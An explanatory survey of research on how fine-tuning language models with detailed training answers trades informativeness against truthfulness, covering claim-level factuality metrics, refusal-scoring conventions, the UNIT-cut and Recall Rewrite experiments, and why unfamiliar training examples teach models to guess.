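# Informativeness and truthfulness when language models are fine-tuned on elaborate task-specific data

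## What do informativeness and truthfulness mean, and how are they measured?

Informativeness is how much relevant detail an answer gives, and truthfulness is how accurate its factual claims are. Fine-tuning a language model on long, expert-written answers tends to make its own answers more informative, but it can also make them less truthful.

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning. They collect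 prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. They often then train the model further using human ratings or automatic rewards.

Parametric knowledge consists of the facts a model can produce without looking anything up. Most of it comes from pre-training, where well-known facts appear many times. Datasets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are tiny by comparison. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used 3,468 prompts and answers. They regard SFT as a poor way to add facts to a model, since a fact has to appear in a lot of training text before the model can recall it reliably. Even so, a training answer trains the model on particular facts as well as on when to answer, at what length and how confidently.

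Problems arise when the base model lacks those facts. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a widely used set of about a thousand carefully chosen training answers. One answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. A base model has probably seen that reference rarely or never, so training on it may teach the model to supply a citation without teaching it which citation is right. An unfamiliar claim is one that appears in the training data but that the base model does not reliably know, whether or not the claim is true.

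### Truth, honesty and faithfulness

A truthful statement matches the facts, while an honest one matches what the speaker believes. For a language model, the nearest measurable thing to belief is confidence, the probability it assigns to a statement. Wu and colleagues note that a model that accurately reports a mistaken belief is honest but says something false. A model can also be truthful without being honest, as when it states a wild guess as if it were certain and turns out to be right.

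Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplies, so a summary that repeats the document's mistakes is faithful but untruthful. Researchers use "hallucination" for failures of either kind. Becker and colleagues restrict it to claims that contradict real-world facts. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, instead treats hallucination as deviation from the training data and separates it from factuality. By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training text is not hallucinating, even though its answer is now wrong. Most of the work on elaborate fine-tuning data measures truthfulness and uses "hallucination" to mean a fluent but false or unsupported statement.

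### Why one score is not enough

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful but uninformative, so the benchmark grades informativeness separately, by whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

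The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%. Nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Within a family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful and more informative.

The loophole is not specific to those models, which are long obsolete. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had a program search for the instructions that scored best on TruthfulQA. Some of the instructions it found achieved very high truthfulness by eliciting answers like "No comment". The best instructions raised the share of answers that were both true and informative to over 40%, against 30% for a human-written prompt. But most of the instructions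 it found strongly favored truthfulness over informativeness, or the reverse.

### Scoring a long answer

One verdict is enough for a TruthfulQA answer, which is usually a sentence, but a one-page biography contains dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore graded smaller units, and most later work follows the same steps. Wu and colleagues use the example of an answer that describes Paris as the capital of France, with landmarks like the Eiffel Tower and the Palace of Versailles and a population of over three million.

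1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each with one checkable piece of information. There are four here: Paris is the capital of France, it has the Eiffel Tower, it has the Palace of Versailles, and over three million people live there.
2. Retrieve evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia or a web search.
3. Label each claim according to whether the evidence supports it. The first two pass. The palace stands in the town of Versailles, and the city of Paris has a little over two million inhabitants, so the other two fail.
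4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. Two out of four gives a support rate of 50%.

A model's FActScore is the average of this rate over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers about $4 a biography to check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model splits each biography into claims and labels them. Its estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. Later studies mostly use the automatic version on 500 biographies.

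In the biographies, the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. For all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were markedly less accurate than claims near the start. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because pre-training text repeats the early claims, such as nationality and profession, most often, and because early errors lead to later ones. Both patterns matter for any trade-off between detail and accuracy. The extra claims in a longer answer tend to be the ones the model is least likely to get right.

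The method assumes that the source settles each claim beyond dispute, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions reasonably well. In specialist use, equal weighting is the main concern, because a wrong drug dose lowers a model's score no more than a wrong approval date.

Testing only on people with Wikipedia pages is also narrow. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which later papers call WildHalu, uses 7,917 names of people, products, companies, software and much else from real conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers asked models for a paragraph about each and checked the claims against web pages from a Google search. Only about half of the entities (52%) are absent from Wikipedia, although Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark's entities as absent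 from it. Scores are much higher on WildHalu than on biographies, so a support rate is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark. When Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, in the ordinary way, evidence supported 76.6% of its claims on WildHalu and 36.0% in biographies.

Outside biographies, splitting answers into claims becomes a problem. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that FActScore splits up everything in an answer, including remarks that no evidence could settle, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. A successor to FActScore turned a single statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Such redundant claims can raise or lower a score arbitrarily. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, those about a specific event or state,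 with enough context to look them up. It uses neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns such as "he" with names, and it searches Google for each claim. Using this method, Song and colleagues found about two verifiable claims per sentence in model-written biographies and almost none in short stories.

They also had people label 320 claims by hand. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of the "unsupported" claims in this sample were not contradicted by the evidence. Becker and colleagues instead leave out claims that their checker labels "Not known". On these 320 claims, VeriScore's rule would give a support rate of 55%, while leaving out the inconclusive claims would give 95%.

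### Measuring detail

The simplest measure of informativeness is a count of supported claims, but Wu and colleagues use a pairwise judge instead. They give OpenAI's GPT-4o a question and two answers, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model fine-tuned on LIMA. They instruct it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and their instructions include the sentence "Do not take correctness into consideration." To cancel out any preference for the answer shown first, they run each pair in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a win, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

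The informativeness score is the win rate plus half the tie rate. A model with 150 wins, 100 ties and 250 losses over 500 prompts would score 40. A score of 50 means parity with the baseline, so scores from papers that used different baselines cannot be compared.

Telling the judge to ignore truth separates informativeness from truthfulness, which an experiment on their trade-off needs. But it also means that invented details count as informative, so an answer with thirty fabricated claims may well beat one with ten correct claims. Counting only supported claims avoids this problem, but the count is partly a measure of accuracy. The two measures can disagree about whether a model has become less informative. If a model stops making false claims and changes nothing else, its win rate may drop while its supported-claim count stays the same.

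### Precision, recall and F1@K

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to put accuracy and detail into one number. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, T the number of all its claims, and K a target, the number of supported claims a reader wants. Then:

- precision P = S/T, which is the support rate again
- recall R = min(1, S/K), which rises with each supported claim and stops at the target
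- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), the harmonic mean of the two, or zero if S is zero

Suppose K is 20 and two models answer the same question. Answer A is long and loose, answer B short and careful.

| | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Answer B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Precision ranks B first and F1@20 ranks A first. Both rankings are reasonable, because A has 18 correct claims to B's nine, but 12 of A's claims are unsupported and only one of B's is.

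Whether A or B scores higher on F1@K depends on K. With K at 10, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.90, but the order switches at K = 14. Choosing K means deciding how much detail is worth having, and papers choose it differently. Wei and colleagues treat it as the user's preferred length. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced in a domain, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) fixes it at 20 for biographies, and finds that the choice of K, evidence source or judge can each move scores more than the training methods being compared do. On Wei and colleagues' own questions, *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on F1@64 and 66.4 on F1@178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8,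 but scored only 73.5 on F1@64.

When an answer has fewer supported claims than the target K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current F1. For answer B that threshold is 0.30, so adding a claim that is more likely wrong than right can still raise the expected F1@20. Precision would fall on average unless the new claim had at least a 90% chance of being right. Selecting models by F1@K with a high target therefore favors a fair amount of guessing, while selecting by precision alone favors short answers.

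### How refusals count

A refusal, an answer that declines to give the information, contains no claims, so its support rate is zero divided by zero, and papers handle this case differently. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported in the score they label FActScore, which matches TruthfulQA's treatment of "No comment". F1@K gives a refusal zero because it has no supported claims.

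The choice can reverse a result. Becker and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with Recall Rewrite, a method that removes from the training answers whatever the base model could not consistently recall. Asked for 500 biographies, the ordinary model refused 4 times and the Recall Rewrite model 252 times. Their published scores and refusal counts are enough to work out roughly what the other conventions would have given:

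| A refusal counts as | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported (as published) | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Nothing (left out) | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| Zero | 33.3 | 26.0 |

Recall Rewrite is far ahead under the first convention, clearly ahead under the second and behind under the third. The middle row is the fairest guide to how accurate the model is when it answers, but the comparison is still uneven because refusals remove the hardest people from one model's average and not the other's. The total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this drop and attribute the higher score to the model being more conservative about when to answer.

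Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with commercial models. Claude 3 Haiku had the best support rate on WildHalu, 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it answered only 73% of the prompts, while GPT-4o answered 95%. They added a strict score that gives one point if every claim in an answer is correct, and zero if the answer contains any error or the model refuses. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest on this measure.

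Very short answers raise the same difficulty as refusals. One method that Amatya and colleagues tested shortened the model's answers to about one word, and most of them contained nothing to check. Its precision on general fact-seeking instructions was 0.101 when answers with nothing to check were scored as zero, and 0.781 when they were left out.

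## What does elaborate training data do to detail and accuracy?

Removing unfamiliar claims from elaborate training answers makes a model more accurate but sometimes less detailed. Wu and colleagues ran the main experiment on this in 2025, using two datasets, LIMA and LFRQA. Both are considered high quality, but models trained on them learn to write quite different amounts.

### LIMA and LFRQA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that a strong base model needs very little fine-tuning data if the data is good. They collected 1,000 prompts with answers. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer forums), 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were creative writing from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and added 50 examples of tasks such as summarization. Stack Exchange answers had to be at least 1,200 characters long and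 have a score of at least 10 from other users. The answers average about 685 tokens (words or pieces of words). The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but more than half of the text.

The results explain why developers came to value such data. Crowd workers rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of test prompts. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In smaller tests, filtering the Stack Exchange answers used for training by quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference.

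But these grades measured helpfulness. On the six-point scale, a clear and complete answer that lacked detail earned a 3, and a higher grade required more information or explanation. Accuracy was not a stated criterion for any of the six grades. The crowd workers simply chose the better answer, so an impressive but wrong detail could easily have counted in the model's favor.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-QA Arena*, built LFRQA (Long-form RobustQA) to test systems that look up documents before answering. It has about 26,000 questions in seven domains: biomedicine, finance, lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing. For every domain except biomedicine, whose answers came from an existing dataset, paid annotators saw a question, the relevant documents and short highlighted extracts. They had to merge all the extracts into one coherent paragraph and cite the documents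 behind each sentence, and they could add anything else useful from the documents. Linguists audited a tenth of every batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 90% of the answers they checked were valid.

Human judges, told to put truthfulness first, preferred the LFRQA answer on 59% of 700 questions and GPT-4's on 30%. But the annotators worked from documents, while a model fine-tuned on only the questions and answers has to produce the same details from its weights. Calling either dataset "expert-written" also overstates the expertise behind it. Many LFRQA documents are forum posts, and its answer on how far to trust Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, summarizes users' opinions.

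Wu and colleagues counted the contents of the versions they used:

| | LIMA | LFRQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with answers | 1,022 | 14,016 |
| Purely information-seeking prompts | 171 | 14,016 |
| Average answer length (words) | 436 | 79 |
| Atomic claims per answer | 44.4 | 8.6 |

LIMA's answers are more than five times as long as LFRQA's but no denser, since answers in both datasets contain roughly one claim every nine or ten words. LFRQA contributes many specialized facts in short paragraphs, while LIMA contributes a small number of very detailed answers. The count of information-seeking prompts excludes any that also involve another kind of task, such as reasoning or giving advice, so many of LIMA's other prompts may still be requests for information.

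### How a model picks up length and depth

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a prompt and the answer so far, and training raises the probability it gives to the answer's next token. Training treats a token that carries a fact the same as one that opens a bullet point. LIMA also puts a special marker at the end of every answer, which the model learns to predict like any other token. A model trained on 400-word answers therefore learns to predict the marker after several hundred words, and has to keep generating text until then.

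A few examples can change the form of a model's answers. The LIMA model at first did poorly on prompts that specified a structure. After the researchers added six training examples with formatting requirements, it could write a marketing plan under prescribed headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%.

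Zhou and colleagues explain such results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use. If that is right, fine-tuning on a thousand answers can teach a model to sound like a specialist without giving it a specialist's knowledge.

LIMA's answer about glial cells, the supporting cells of the brain, shows that detail and accuracy don't always go together. Wu and colleagues' description of it matches an answer that AliceD, a user of Stack Exchange's biology forum, wrote to a question about whether brain cells migrate. AliceD's answer cites six papers and a textbook in under 250 words. One paper supports the claim that glial cells migrate in the adult brain, another describes the cells that wrap nerve fibers in insulation, and others cover stem cells and young neurons.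 The Klämbt reference is a real review of glial migration.

A base model may well have learned that brain cells migrate, but it probably hasn't learned which of six surnames and years belongs to which finding. The pattern of citing a name and a date transfers easily to a new question, where the correct name and date are different.

### Mixed evidence in 2024

Before this experiment, it was unclear whether fine-tuning made models less truthful. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on improved instructions could reduce hallucination, but that overly complex instructions increased it. They used GPT-4 to extract factual statements from answers and judge them from its own knowledge, and its judgments matched human labels more than 91% of the time in each of five domains. However, they varied the complexity of the instructions, and a complex instruction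 can have an answer made up entirely of familiar facts.

Wu and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies with more reassuring results. By their account, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that SFT rarely increases hallucination if training stops early, for example before five epochs (passes through the training data). Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that SFT did not lower scores on benchmarks of factual knowledge.

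The second finding is compatible with a fall in truthfulness. A knowledge benchmark tests particular facts, whereas the model determines which facts a long answer includes. Fine-tuning could leave the model's knowledge intact and still lead it to state more falsehoods, because its answers could include more claims that it would also have got wrong before.

### Estimating what the base model knows

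Wu and colleagues used claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to find unfamiliar claims so that they could test whether these claims reduce accuracy. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduced CCP.

The simplest measure of familiarity would be the probability the base model gives to the claim's words, but that probability can be low for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which kind of claim comes next, how it will be worded, and the information itself. Only the last is relevant to fact-checking, and their method, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), is designed to isolate it.

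For each token in a claim, the method takes the base model's most probable alternatives at that point. A second model, trained to compare the meanings of two texts, then sorts the alternatives into those that preserve the meaning, those that contradict it, and those that do neither. The method ignores the last group and calculates:

- CCP of a token = probability of the same meaning / (probability of the same meaning + probability of a contradiction)
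- uncertainty of a claim = 1 − the product of the CCPs of its tokens

Suppose a training answer contains "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889." The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Word in the answer | Same meaning | Contradiction | Neither | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "completed" | 0.80 ("completed" 0.50, "finished" 0.30) | 0 | 0.20 ("painted") | 1.00 |
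| "1889" | 0.45 | 0.15 ("1887", "1890") | 0.40 ("Paris", "March") | 0.75 |

If every other word has a CCP of 1, the product is 0.75 and the claim's uncertainty is 0.25. Multiplying the plain probabilities of the two words would have given a lower product, about 0.23 (0.50 × 0.45), mostly because the sentence could have used a synonym or gone on to give a place.

An obscure citation scores very differently. Suppose the model gives the right surname a probability of 0.01 and other surnames a total of 0.79, then gives the right year 0.10 and other years a total of 0.70. The CCPs are 0.0125 and 0.125. Their product is about 0.0016, so the uncertainty is over 0.99.

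Fadeeva and colleagues designed the measure for text that a model writes itself. Applying it to human-written training answers was new and has some limitations. Each probability depends on the preceding text, so a claim can look familiar because an earlier sentence implies it. The method cannot assess facts in a table, and it makes little sense for fiction, mathematics or code, which together make up over 40% of LIMA. Wu and colleagues therefore applied it only to purely information-seeking prompts, which make up all of LFRQA but only about a sixth of LIMA.

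### Cutting the least familiar quarter

Their method, UNIT-cut, rewrites the training data in three steps:

1. Split each answer into atomic claims and compute the base model's uncertainty about each one.
2. Rank all the claims in the dataset and mark the most uncertain 25% as unfamiliar.
3. Give the remaining claims to GPT-4o, which joins them into a fluent answer without adding facts. If every claim in an answer is familiar, the original stays. If none is, the new answer is an apology with no information.

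They then fine-tuned two small open base models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, on the new answers and compared each with the same base model fine-tuned on the originals. They trained each model for three epochs on 10%, 40%, 70% or 100% of LFRQA, with or without LIMA, which gave 16 pairs of models. They tested these on 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu entities. They measured truthfulness by the support rate and informativeness with the GPT-4o judge that ignores correctness. An informativeness score of 50 means the model is as informative as one fine-tuned on LIMA.

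These are the biography scores for some of the pairs. Each cell gives the score with the original answers, then the score after cutting.

| Base model | Training data | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10% of LFRQA | 56.5 → 59.7 | 22.1 → 16.0 |
| Llama | 40% of LFRQA | 53.4 → 65.5 | 15.6 → 9.5 |
| Llama | 70% of LFRQA | 49.2 → 70.0 | 16.8 → 10.6 |
| Llama | 100% of LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 15.6 → 10.0 |
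| Llama | 10% of LFRQA + LIMA | 51.0 → 61.3 | 34.7 → 23.0 |
| Llama | 100% of LFRQA + LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 26.3 → 12.8 |
| Qwen | 10% of LFRQA | 41.1 → 55.5 | 46.3 → 49.0 |
| Qwen | 100% of LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen | 10% of LFRQA + LIMA | 33.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 48.4 |
| Qwen | 100% of LFRQA + LIMA | 44.6 → 49.9 | 36.3 → 44.7 |

Llama's results fit the expected pattern best. As the share of LFRQA used for training rose from 10% to 100%, its truthfulness fell from 56.5 to 50.2 on biographies and from 82.2 to 73.8 on WildHalu. Removing unfamiliar claims from the full dataset raised truthfulness by 20.4 points on biographies and 15.1 on WildHalu. It also lowered informativeness on biographies by 5.6 points, though some of that loss may be invented detail, which the judge counts as informative.

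Cutting raised truthfulness by 1 to 21 points in all 32 comparisons, across both base models and both benchmarks. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same data and base models, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

### More data did not mean more detail

As the share of LFRQA in its training data grew, Llama became both less informative and less truthful, which is hard to explain as a simple trade-off between the two. Its informativeness on biographies fell from 22.1 to 15.6. Adding LIMA did produce a trade-off, raising Llama's informativeness on biographies by 11 to 14 points at every share of LFRQA and lowering truthfulness by 3 to 6.

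Answer length probably accounts for much of this. LFRQA's answers average 79 words, so training on more of them teaches the model to write a short paragraph. LIMA supplied about 42% of the examples when the researchers combined it with a tenth of LFRQA, and about 7% when they combined it with all of LFRQA. Llama's informativeness was 8 points lower with the full LFRQA dataset. In this experiment, the detail in a model's answers depended more on the typical length of the training answers than on how many facts the dataset contained.

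Unfamiliar claims may not be what caused Llama's decline in truthfulness. If the 10% subset was a random sample, it contained about the same proportion of unfamiliar claims as the full dataset. The full dataset had about ten times as many of them, but it also involved ten times as much training, since the number of epochs was fixed. Either difference could have lowered truthfulness.

Qwen's truthfulness did not decline. As the share of LFRQA grew, it rose from 41.1 to 49.6 on biographies and stayed at about 80 on WildHalu. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are more vulnerable because more of the knowledge in the training data is unfamiliar to them. That may be true, but Qwen did not appear to be the stronger model on biographies, where it scored below Llama with seven of the eight sets of original answers. Qwen's answers were also much more informative than Llama's, so its claims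 may have been harder to get right.

Cutting unfamiliar claims made Llama less informative in all 16 comparisons but made Qwen more informative in 11 of 16. Adding LIMA made Qwen less truthful on both benchmarks at every share of LFRQA, and in most cases less informative on biographies.

### Was unfamiliarity really the cause?

UNIT-cut changes several things at once. Removing a quarter of the claims from LFRQA lowers the average from 8.6 to about 6.4 per answer. GPT-4o also rewrites the annotators' answers, with instructions to use logical conjunctions frequently, and some answers may become apologies. The researchers did not report a control in which GPT-4o rewrote the answers after a random quarter of the claims was removed, which would have been useful.

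Shorter answers could raise truthfulness by themselves, because the later claims in a biography tend to be the least accurate. Llama's results make this a serious possibility. With the original answers, truthfulness fell as the amount of LFRQA grew. With the cut answers, it rose from 59.7 to 70.5, while informativeness fell from 16 to 10. If cutting only removed a source of harm, we would expect truthfulness to stop falling but not to rise. The rise suggests that the model also learned something from the cut answers, which could be caution or just brevity.

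Another weakness is that the 25% threshold defines "unfamiliar" relative to the rest of the dataset, so UNIT-cut removes a quarter of the claims whether the base model knows nearly all of them or hardly any. The published cut-offs appear to be the product of the CCPs with a minus sign in front. If so, UNIT-cut removes LIMA claims with a product below about 0.037 and LFRQA claims below about 0.0025, and a claim at 0.01 would count as unfamiliar in LIMA but familiar in LFRQA. LIMA's cut-off would remove between 35% and 50% of LFRQA's claims.

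Becker and colleagues repeated UNIT-cut with a newer small model, Qwen 3 4B, and crowd-written answers from the OASST1 dataset. The support rate rose from 36.0% to 45.1% on biographies and from 76.6% to 81.2% on WildHalu. The number of supported claims barely changed, from 5,061 to 5,043 on biographies and from 8,059 to 8,111 on WildHalu. By these figures, the model made about a third fewer unsupported claims in its biographies. Nearly all of the reduction in total claims came from claims that the evidence contradicted.

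### Varying only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They labelled each claim as known or unknown by asking the base model five questions about it, twice each, and checking how consistent its answers were. This standard does not depend on the rest of the dataset. They then made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 informative answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that required factual knowledge, 100% were known in one set, 50% in another and 0% in the third. All three sets kept the claims that required no factual knowledge, such as opinions.

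| Known share | Claims per training answer | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Support rate, biographies | Support rate, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 of 500 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 of 500 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 of 500 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Shorter training answers cannot explain the advantage of the all-known set, because its answers contained the most claims. If brevity made models accurate, the 0% set should have produced the most accurate model. Becker and colleagues note that they could not hold the number of claims constant, since unknown claims are rarer than known ones.

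All three training sets contained 302 examples of refusing, but the effect of these examples depended on the other answers. When those answers stuck to known facts, the refusals led the model to decline 43% of the biographies. When half or more of the factual claims were unknown, the refusals had almost no effect. Unfamiliar claims in the training answers seem to have made the model more willing to answer, even though the training data also showed it how to decline.

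The refusals also make the support rates harder to compare, because the all-known model probably declined the hardest biographies. Suppose it refused everyone the 50% model refused, and the 50% model made about the same number of claims per person. The two models could then have been equally accurate on the 286 people they both covered if the 50% model's support rate was about 22% on the other 201. That is quite possible, since ChatGPT's support rate was only 16% on the most obscure people in the original FActScore study. The all-known model may therefore be better at choosing when to refuse without being any more accurate when it answers.

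Another comparison by Becker and colleagues keeps refusals nearly constant. They filtered the training answers with several definitions of "known", keeping 100 refusals in the training set each time. A lenient filter retained 85% of the claims that required knowledge, and a strict one retained 62%. The model trained with the lenient filter refused 38 biographies and had a support rate of 43.2%, while the one trained with the strict filter refused 40 and had a support rate of 49.3%. This time, length may explain the difference. The strictly filtered training answers had fewer claims on average (14.9 against 16.9), and the model trained on them made fewer supported claims in its biographies (2,802 against 3,870).

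The simplest explanation for both the gain in the three-set experiment and the gain from the stricter filter is that unfamiliar claims in the training answers make the model less truthful. Refusals could explain only the first gain, and length only the second. The evidence from controlled training sets that unfamiliar claims have this effect is still limited to one small model and one dataset.

It is also unclear how the harm grows with the number of unfamiliar claims. If it were proportional, the support rates for the 50% set should have been about halfway between those for the other two, but they were almost identical to those for the 0% set. The base model knew 79% of the claims that required knowledge in unfiltered OASST1, which puts that dataset in the untested range between 50% and 100%. If the harm levels off within that range, a dataset with a modest share of unfamiliar claims could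 do nearly as much harm as one with only unfamiliar claims.

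## Why can accurate training answers lead a model to state falsehoods?

A true training answer can make a model less truthful through overreach or factual forgetting. In overreach, the model learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers. Asked about an obscure chemist, for example, it writes a confident page with an invented birthplace and prizes. In factual forgetting, the model gets facts wrong that it used to get right, such as which country Milan is in.

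Papers often conflate overreach with forgetting. For example, *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) blames hallucinations on training answers that exceed the model's knowledge, an overreach explanation, but part of the evidence it cites comes from experiments that measured the loss of correct answers. Distinguishing the two requires different test questions, because overreach occurs on subjects the base model never knew, while forgetting can only occur on facts it did know.

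### Learning to answer regardless

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained overreach in a 2023 talk that later papers regularly cite. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. A training example might pair a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model already has that link, so the example only teaches it to use the link in its answer. Another example might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. If that title never appeared in pre-training, the example teaches the model to give a film title even when it can't read one off the graph.

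The people who write training answers can't avoid this by being careful, because they don't know what is in the model's graph. Schulman predicted the same problem for small models trained on the output of larger ones, since the larger model's answers draw on a larger graph. He also warned that badly chosen answers could teach a model not to give information that is in its graph.

A small calculation shows why a model would learn to guess. Suppose the training data gives the birthplaces of 100 obscure people, and the base model has no information about any of them. The correct answer is London for 40 of them, Paris for 35 and Chicago for 25. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. As long as the model can't tell these people apart, it minimizes its average penalty by giving London 40%, Paris 35% and Chicago 25%, which results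 in a penalty of 1.08. If it put half its probability on "I don't know" and divided the rest in the same proportions, the average penalty would rise to 1.77. Training therefore discourages the model from saying "I don't know", even though every training answer is true.

### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a testable prediction. They propose that a fine-tuned model falls back on a "blind guess" when a question is unfamiliar:

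P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here s_i is the training target for example i, and L is the penalty for predicting P when the target is s_i. The question doesn't appear in P, so the blind guess is the same whatever the user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar training examples, like the 40%, 35% and 25% above.

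The clearest test used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each question was by the probability that the base model, Llama 2 7B, gave to the correct letter. They then fine-tuned the model on two versions of the data. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the correct answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models tended to choose the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

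This is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because nobody would expect a model to favor B and C on hard questions for any other reason. The cut-off for "unfamiliar" works out to a probability below about 70% for the correct letter, so the effect doesn't require the model to know nothing about the answer during training.

A second experiment used short trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, with three versions of the training answers:

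- Every question had its correct answer. The resulting model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had the answer "I don't know" instead. This model increasingly said "I don't know" as familiarity fell.
- The same number of questions had the answer "I don't know", but Kang and colleagues chose them at random. This model said it about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

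The random version shows that examples of refusing work only when they are attached to questions the model can't answer. This may explain why the training refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment had much effect only when the other training answers used only known facts. If the refusals were about subjects the base model didn't know, they were the only unfamiliar examples in the all-known set, so the model's blind guess was to refuse. In the other sets, most of the unfamiliar examples had informative answers, so its blind guess was to answer.

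The pattern also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 but abstained when doing so scored 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala similarly criticizes post-training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

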